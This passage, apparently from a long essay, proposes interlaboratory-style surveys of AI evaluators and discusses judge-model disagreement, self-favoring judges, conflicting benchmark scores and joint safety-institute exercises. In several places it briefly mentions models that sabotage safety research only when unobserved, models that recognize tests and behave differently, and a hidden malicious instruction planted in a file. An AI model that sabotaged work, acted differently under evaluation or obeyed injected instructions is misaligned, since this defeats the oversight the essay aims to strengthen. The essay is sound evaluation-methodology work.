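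Two graders who tossed coins would agree on half the steps, so GPT-5.2's marks were not just erratic. Extreme severity could explain the figure. If the people passed 64% of steps and a judge failed every step, they would agree on 36%. The agreement rates alone cannot confirm this, but the design of the test makes it plausible, because each judge had to operate the application itself and could have failed working steps when it got stuck.

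GPT-5.2 had been a strict but sensible judge when Petrova and Burden gave it finished transcripts. Evaluators therefore need to recheck a judge that does well in one kind of test before using it in another. GPT-5.2's low price may tempt them to skip this check. Grading a scripted task cost about 9 cents with GPT-5.2 and $1.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A smaller comparison in *MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fits the milder pattern. The benchmark tests whether models can predict how edits to low-level computer code change its behavior. On a sample of 100 items, a second judge gave higher scores but ranked the top three models in the same order. Repeated runs with the original judge stayed within 1.15 points of the first scores on a 100-point scale. Part of each score did not depend on a judge, because the researchers ran the code to find the correct answer.

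### Judges that grade their own company's models

A company's judge model may favor its own responses or those of the company's other models. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested this with 50 medical conversations, deleting the second half of the user's last message from each. A safe response would acknowledge or ask about the missing information, and an unsafe one would give a confident, definitive answer. Four models, each from a different company, responded to all 50 conversations and then served as judges. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge considered unsafe.

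| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own responses unsafe, while the other three judges rated an average of 30% of them unsafe. It ranked second-safest of the four models when it was the only judge, and third when all four judges were used. The four-judge ranking stayed the same when Afrasyab left out any one judge.

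GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models' responses overall, which accounts for some of the 16-point gap. Afrasyab estimated that about 10 or 11 points remained after allowing for this leniency. For GPT-5.5 alone, 50 conversations are too few to rule out chance. The evidence for the four judges together is somewhat stronger. Of the 24 ways to pair four judges with four companies, the real pairing showed the strongest favoritism. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which is the lowest probability this test can produce.

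Favoritism does not appear to affect every judge. Claude Opus 4.8 did not favor its own responses after the same adjustment for leniency. Petrova and Burden reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points.

Afrasyab then had two independent clinicians assess 50 of the responses without knowing which model wrote them. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The clinicians agreed with each other on 74% of the responses, so how lenient the judges looked depended on which clinician they were compared with.

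Agreement among the judges did not guarantee safety. The judges unanimously approved 31 of the responses, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. A survey organizer who used the judges' majority verdict as the target value would have counted those rejections as errors.

The test material had faults too. The 50 responses came from 33 shortened conversations, and Afrasyab judged that 14 of them could still be answered safely without the deleted text. Seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where a confident answer is often appropriate. Across all 50 conversations, the judges disagreed more about these doubtful items than about the sound ones. Some of their disagreement may therefore be due to poor test items, much as processed serum made some laboratories look less consistent than they were with patients' blood.

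### Scores from different organizations

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared results published by different organizations. It covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, drawn from leaderboards, developers and independent testers. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to compare it with.

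In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported a score for the same model, benchmark and measure. The scores diverged in 94 of these cases (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues counted scores as divergent if the highest and lowest differed by more than 5% of the measure's full range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

This limit has some of the weaknesses of a fixed allowable error in a laboratory survey. It doesn't account for chance, which matters more in short tests. Two organizations using the same 50 questions can exceed the limit by marking three of them differently, but with 1,000 questions they would have to mark at least 51 differently. The limit can also miss important differences near the top of the scale. A model that scores 95% makes five times as many errors as one that scores 99%, yet the scores are only 4 points apart.

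Some of the reported gaps are large. Three organizations published scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. One organization reported a score of 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and another reported 61.8%. However, Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models.

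Mismatched names could also explain other gaps. Reuel and colleagues used software to decide when different labels meant the same thing. In the samples they checked, it was right for 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of measures and 77.4% of benchmark names. Merging two different benchmarks would create a false disagreement, while failing to match two names for the same benchmark would hide a real comparison. The 181 cases are also not a random sample, because well-known models are more likely than obscure ones to be tested by several organizations.

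The 51.9% figure is therefore good evidence that published scores often conflict, but it does not estimate how often two organizations would disagree if they tested the same model under the same conditions. The rate falls to 7.2% when all combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party are counted, probably because many of the parties had not reported the same measure.

Readers usually cannot tell why two results conflict. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The missing settings included the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. When developers and independent testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the independent testers supplied 16.6%.

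### Joint exercises by government institutes

Government institutes that test AI have run joint evaluations through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which changed its name in late 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises and found no later one published by the network.

| Date | Subject | Leading institutes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot test of one general-purpose model | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
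| February 2025 | Safety in different languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, and cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

The exercises resemble interlaboratory surveys because several organizations took part in testing the same systems, but they had a different purpose. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, describes the pilot as a proof of concept to begin clarifying how to conduct international testing. The second exercise aimed to build a shared way to test models in many languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

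The third exercise had participants from eight countries and the European Commission. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the part on leaks and fraud used nine languages, with two models as agents and two others as judges. The participants were mainly interested in the problems of testing agents and treated the models' results as secondary.

The institutes did not work independently, as laboratories in a survey should. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes participants coming together to align their approaches. That is sensible if the aim is a common method, but it removes many of the differences that a survey is meant to measure. Even if the institutes had obtained similar results, they might still have disagreed when each chose its own harness, settings and grader.

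Not every participant ran the tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations. At most three institutes' results could therefore be compared in that part of the exercise, which is too few to estimate how widely institutes differ.

The human grading in the part on leaks and fraud was not fully independent either. The people who checked the agents' behavior could see the judge models' verdicts, whereas Im and Afrasyab withheld judges' verdicts from their human graders. Reading a judge's explanation may make a person more inclined to accept it, so agreement between people and judges in the exercise is weaker evidence that the judges were right.

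Smaller collaborations have continued. After the third exercise suggested that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested this in 12 routine tasks, such as handling the paperwork for a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the work as a joint evaluation that also let the institutes share expertise.

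## What a first survey of AI evaluators would need to show

In the earliest of the joint exercises, the pilot of November 2024, evaluators got clearly different results from the same model. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores as 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%.

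The three teams then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's output, and to limits on how much the model could write. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100.

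Evaluators can therefore disagree even on an easy test with a stored answer to every question. But the pilot is weak evidence of how often they disagree in practice, because only three teams took part, their experts met every week, and no decision depended on the scores.

### Five findings

A survey comparable to the one in 1946 would have to establish five things. These are inferred from the laboratory surveys, and the table's last column compares them with the pilot.

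| Finding | What would establish it | The 2024 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators report different results for the same system | Independent results from several evaluators on one fixed system | Yes, though the teams conferred |
| The gap is larger than chance | Repeated runs, and enough test items to estimate sampling error | Yes; the US and UK margins were about half a point |
| The gap could reverse a decision | A decision limit that the organizer sets beforehand | No limit |
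| The sources of the gap can be separated | Full records, or specimens that isolate each step | Yes for GSM8K, after the teams shared code |
| The gap appears in ordinary work | Results on cases that the evaluators did not know were tests | No |

Readers could not tell from the first two findings alone whether the disagreement affected any decision, just as they could not tell from the early CVs. The sources of the disagreement matter because the remedy depends on them. Better training for human graders would not have narrowed the GSM8K gap, which disappeared when the teams changed two settings.

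Evidence about ordinary work is the hardest to get. An organizer could adapt New York's recheck of patients' specimens by asking evaluators for the complete logs of a finished commercial evaluation. A reference group would then regrade the outputs and rerun a sample of the items. This would work only if the same version of the model still existed and the client agreed.

### Choosing what to send

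The organizer could send finished transcripts for evaluators to grade. A second option is to send a fixed model with fixed test items, as the pilot did. The third is to send a fixed model and only a question, such as whether a customer-service agent makes changes that company policy forbids in more than 2% of the requests where it should refuse. They test different parts of an evaluator's work:

| Step | Transcripts | Model and items | Model and question |
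|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the property | Only if the organizer gives no definition | Only if the organizer gives no definition | Yes |
| Choosing or writing test items | No | No | Yes |
| Running the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grading the outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combining marks into a verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transcripts are cheap and never change. A small consultancy can grade them without access to the model or the computers to run it. Im has released the recorded customer-service episodes from the study of four graders, along with the human labels. These would be good practice material, but a blind survey needs new transcripts because the labels for these are public.

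A model with fixed items can also test how evaluators run the model. The organizer can run one copy that everyone uses, or send out the model's files for evaluators to run themselves, which is like mailing freeze-dried serum that each laboratory has to dissolve. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the network of institutes now called NAAIMES, warns that a model can perform worse than it should because someone compressed it to save memory, because the software that runs it has a bug, or because the template that formats its prompts is wrong. If the organizer runs the model, such faults affect everyone equally, and the survey can't detect differences in how evaluators set it up.

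Giving evaluators a model and only a question is closest to what Belk and Sunderman did, since each evaluator has to carry out the whole procedure. It is also the most expensive option, and its results are the hardest to explain.

An organizer could estimate how much each step contributes to the disagreement by sending all three to the same evaluators. Suppose the standard deviation of their scores is 3 points for transcripts, 6 for a model with items and 9 for a model with a question. The variances are 9, 36 and 81. Grading and combining marks would account for 9 of the 81, running the model for 27, and defining the property and choosing items for the remaining 45. The subtraction assumes that these contributions are unrelated. If strict graders also tend to write difficult items, it overstates how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of items.

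For a first survey, the best main specimen is a model with a question about it, because it shows whether clients would get different verdicts from different evaluators. The organizer should also send transcripts to grade, since they cost so little. If evaluators disagree about the model but agree on the transcripts, grading is probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

### Systems with a known fault

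The nearest AI equivalent of a weighed amount of glucose is a system with a fault the organizer has planted. For example, the organizer could start with an agent that reliably refuses forbidden requests and add software that makes it carry out a random 10% of them. An evaluator who tried 200 such requests should find 20 violations, give or take 4, so one who reported only 4 would have missed most of them.

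Planted faults would be particularly useful for checking reassuring results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research. The institute found no sabotage, but cautioned that it might not catch a model that sabotaged work only when it was confident it would go unnoticed. Running the tests on a model trained to do this would show whether they can detect it. The organizer should also send an otherwise identical model without the fault, so that an evaluator who flags every model does not get a perfect score.

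Reference evaluators should also measure the planted rate, because it may differ from the rate the organizer intended. In the 1971 survey, some of the added calcium may have stuck to the glass vials. Similarly, an evaluator's instructions might suppress a planted fault, or the underlying model might add violations of its own. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one. The organizer can set the rate precisely by using added software to produce the fault, but the behavior is artificial. Training the fault into the model may produce more natural behavior, but the organizer then has to measure the rate.

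Some properties have no correct value that anyone could plant, such as the quality of a counseling session. A panel of experts can supply a reference value if it is large enough. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counseling sessions in Japanese. On one scale, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.20, which means that only about a fifth of the variation reflected differences between the sessions. The estimated reliability for the average of 15 experts was 0.79. The usual formula for an average of k raters, each with reliability r, gives the same figure:

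reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 15 × 0.20 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.20) = 0.79.

In fact only 8 to 10 experts rated each session, which by the same formula gives a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.71. Three AI graders had reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.94 when they repeated their own ratings, but that precision alone does not make them better judges of counseling than the panel.

Even a reliable panel average can be biased if the experts share a mistaken view. If experts dispute what the property means, the organizer should not declare a target value, but can still report how widely evaluators differ and how many reach each verdict.

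### A protocol

The following protocol adapts the laboratory surveys to AI. It is not a published proposal, although some of its steps also appear in guidance or proposals for AI evaluators.

Before sending anything, the organizer asks people who act on evaluations, such as buyers and regulators, what result would change their decision. They may disagree, as Elion-Gerritzen's physicians did, so the organizer may need to set two or three limits. Participants also agree in advance on what the organizer will publish and when. For example, the organizer might promise to publish every score within six months, under a code instead of the participant's name. Without such a promise, an embarrassing result might go unpublished, as with the College's 1949 survey.

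In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose several levels of disclosure for commercial evaluations. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous combined findings, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. A survey should publish more than this short statement, because the spread of results is its main finding, but it can still withhold dangerous details. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency except for sensitive material such as methods of bypassing a model's safeguards.

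The organizer then chooses at least two systems for each property, preferably with similar but not identical levels of it. This allows a Youden plot, which helps separate an evaluator's general severity from errors specific to one system. Each system gets a code name so that evaluators can't look up its published scores. NAAIMES tells evaluators to compare early results with those scores and investigate large differences. That is a sensible way to catch a faulty setup, but in a survey it would pull everyone's results toward the same published number. Some models will reveal their names if asked, so the organizer should check for this beforehand.

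Each evaluator follows its usual procedure, with its usual staff, and does not discuss the work with other participants. It repeats the whole test several times, starting with fresh attempts by the model each time. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint exercise, in which institutes ran two models ten times on each task in two sets of hacking challenges. In one set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other for 49%. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so five repeats is a reasonable starting point.

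Evaluators also submit a full record. NAAIMES recommends keeping the model version, provider, test code version, prompts, settings and scoring rules, along with complete logs from the model and any judge. For a survey, evaluators should add how many hours they spent and who did the work, because this information would help reveal whether the survey received special care.

Once the organizer has everyone's results, the evaluators can share code and read transcripts together, as the three institutes did in the pilot. That was a good way to trace the causes of disagreement, but a survey has to record the disagreement before anyone starts to remove it.

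The organizer could also have a cooperating company commission an evaluation of one of the survey systems, to see how evaluators do their ordinary work. CBS used a cooperating physician in much the same way in 1965. Evaluators would agree in advance that one of their commissions during the following year might be a test, without knowing which.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Twelve evaluators test an agent that would pass 50% of a very large pool of items. Each evaluator draws 200 items independently from the pool and runs each item once. Even if their methods were identical, their scores would vary with a standard deviation of

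√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

This figure includes chance variation from both the choice of items and the agent's attempts. If 12 evaluators were identical, the standard deviation among their results would exceed about 4.7 points by chance only one time in 20.

Suppose the observed standard deviation is 9 points. Because variances add, the part that sampling does not explain is

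√(9² − 3.5²) = 8.3 points.

If every evaluator uses the same 200 items, a difficult set lowers everyone's score equally, so luck in choosing items can't make evaluators disagree. The only remaining source of chance disagreement is variation between attempts. If the agent always passes 80 of the items, always fails 80 and passes the other 40 half the time, the number of passes has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.2 items. That is 1.6 percentage points. Subtracting its variance from that of the 9-point spread leaves a standard deviation of 8.9 points unexplained.

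The difference matters more when the evaluators' results are closer together. With an observed standard deviation of 4 points, 1.9 points would remain unexplained for independently drawn items and 3.7 for shared ones. An organizer who used the first calculation for shared items would wrongly attribute most of the disagreement to chance. But in this example, luck in choosing the shared items would typically move the whole group's results about 3 points away from the agent's true pass rate, and comparing the evaluators would not reveal it.

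To see whether the disagreement matters, the organizer counts how many evaluators' scores fall on each side of the decision limit. Suppose the 12 scores from independently drawn items are 34, 40, 43, 45, 47, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57, 60 and 66, and an evaluator approves the agent if the agent's score reaches the limit.

| Limit | Approve | Reject | Pairs of evaluators with opposite verdicts | Smaller group expected from sampling alone |
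|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 | 1 | 17% | fewer than 0.1 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 55% | about 6 |
| 60% | 2 | 10 | 30% | fewer than 0.1 |
| 70% | 0 | 12 | 0% | 0 |

The even split at 50% is no evidence that the evaluators differ. That limit equals the agent's true pass rate, so identical evaluators would also split about evenly. The two approvals at 60% are much stronger evidence of a difference, because sampling alone would almost never produce even one.

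The table also shows why the organizer must fix the limit before seeing the scores. Otherwise, someone could choose 50% to embarrass the evaluators or 70% to defend them.

Including a second agent would show whether the disagreement affects choices between systems. Suppose the two agents' true pass rates are 45% and 55%, and each evaluator draws separate items for each agent. If the unexplained 8.3 points come entirely from differences in how strict evaluators are with both agents, they cancel when an evaluator compares the two. The difference between the agents' scores then has a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 2% of evaluators would rank the worse agent first. If the 8.3 points instead arise separately for each agent, the standard deviation is 12.7 points, and about 22% would rank the worse agent first. A buyer could rely on almost any evaluator in the first case, but should consult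 several in the second.

### Objections

Evaluators may disagree because they mean different things by the same word. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 tests of agents' behavior. Sixteen check for failures in individual actions, 28 score by fixed rules, and 24 measure safety but not whether the agent is useful. According to the study, contradictory results are to be expected. In the third joint exercise, for example, when a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, an agent that refused the user's harmless request failed the test, even though it had done nothing dangerous. An evaluator concerned only with harm would have passed it.

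Evaluators may define "safe" differently, so not every difference between their results is an error. The survey is still useful, because a client who reads that an agent is safe may not know which definition the evaluator used. The organizer can send half the transcripts with a definition and half without. If evaluators agree only when they have the definition, they need clearer terms more than better technique.

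A second difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a sealed vial of serum, can change during the survey or recognize that it is being tested. Companies update the models they offer online, so the organizer should use a fixed copy where possible. Otherwise, the organizer can run the same small set of items throughout the survey to check for drift, much as a laboratory uses a control specimen.

Test recognition is harder to deal with. NAAIMES notes that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, and that a model may recognize a test without saying so. The UK institute acknowledged that this complicated its own sabotage results. Recognition could also cause evaluators to disagree, because one who writes realistic scenarios and another who writes obvious tests may see different behavior from the same model. The survey should therefore record how often the model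 says it is being tested, and compare results from more and less realistic items. Neither step would reveal a model that recognized every test and never mentioned it. The problem doesn't arise when evaluators grade finished transcripts, because nothing they do can change the model's behavior.

The small number of evaluators is a more practical limitation. The institutes' network has ten members, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds that their roles in the joint exercises differed greatly. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks and graded outputs in the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model. A survey would probably also need to include private firms and university groups.

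A small survey can show that evaluators disagree, as the pilot did with three, but it can't establish how much evaluators disagree in general. If five evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, the standard deviation for all similar evaluators could plausibly be from 5 to 26, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. With 20 evaluators and the same standard deviation, the range narrows to about 7 to 13. Adding more systems would help the organizer understand the five evaluators better, but it would not make them more representative. A planted fault is particularly useful in a small survey because its target value doesn't depend on an average of the participants.

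Finally, evaluators could agree because they make the same error, like the laboratories that measured cholesterol without extraction. NAAIMES recommends established testing software such as Inspect or Moonshot, which reduces individual programming mistakes. But a fault in widely used software could bias many evaluators' results, just as a bad batch of commercial reagent could bias many laboratories' results. Evaluators may also use the same judge model and so share its errors. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and AI companies' staff often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter.

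Dropping any judge made by the company whose model is being tested only partly solves the problem because, as Afrasyab points out, each model then faces a different panel of judges, and some panels are stricter than others. Agreement is more convincing when evaluators used different software and judges, and most convincing when their results also match a planted fault. If evaluators all agree but miss the fault, that is a more serious problem than disagreement.

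### Proposals to test or accredit evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues come closest to proposing proficiency testing for AI evaluators. They want individual evaluators to demonstrate their skills in independent tests, as forensic laboratory staff do, and suggest hiding some test cases in routine work where feasible. The organizations running the tests would follow the ISO/IEC standard *General requirements for the competence of proficiency testing providers* (2023). Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet.

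Their proposal is mainly about whether a person can apply a method properly. They recognize that a skilled person can still use a poor method, so they want other institutions to check the methods. The survey described here would instead compare whole organizations, including their choice of method. The two would complement each other, because an organization with well-qualified staff could still reach a different verdict from its competitors.

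Other proposals rely more on review. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) suggests that a European taskforce vet and approve outside evaluators, review them periodically, and audit their methods and results. An audit can find a poorly documented test or an unsupported conclusion. But auditing one evaluator at a time may not reveal that two well-documented evaluations of the same system would lead to opposite decisions.

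Singapore has gone further toward accrediting testers. Singapore EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that a minister announced the scheme in May 2026 and that its launch is planned by the third quarter. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors will compare a firm's testing services with published guidelines and check its track record, finances, operations and scope of business. Accreditation lasts 12 months. The published criteria do not mention a blind test on a system whose faults the assessors already know. Adding one at each renewal would be a fairly small change, and if every firm tested the same system, the results would also provide the data for a survey.

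American states are starting to regulate evaluators too. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organizations apply for official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Companies do not have to use a designated evaluator. Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. These requirements resemble Medicare's original conditions for laboratories, but Medicare set its conditions two decades after the first laboratory survey, so regulators could look up how much laboratories had disagreed. Illinois will have similar evidence when its requirement takes effect only if someone runs a first survey of AI evaluators before 2028.
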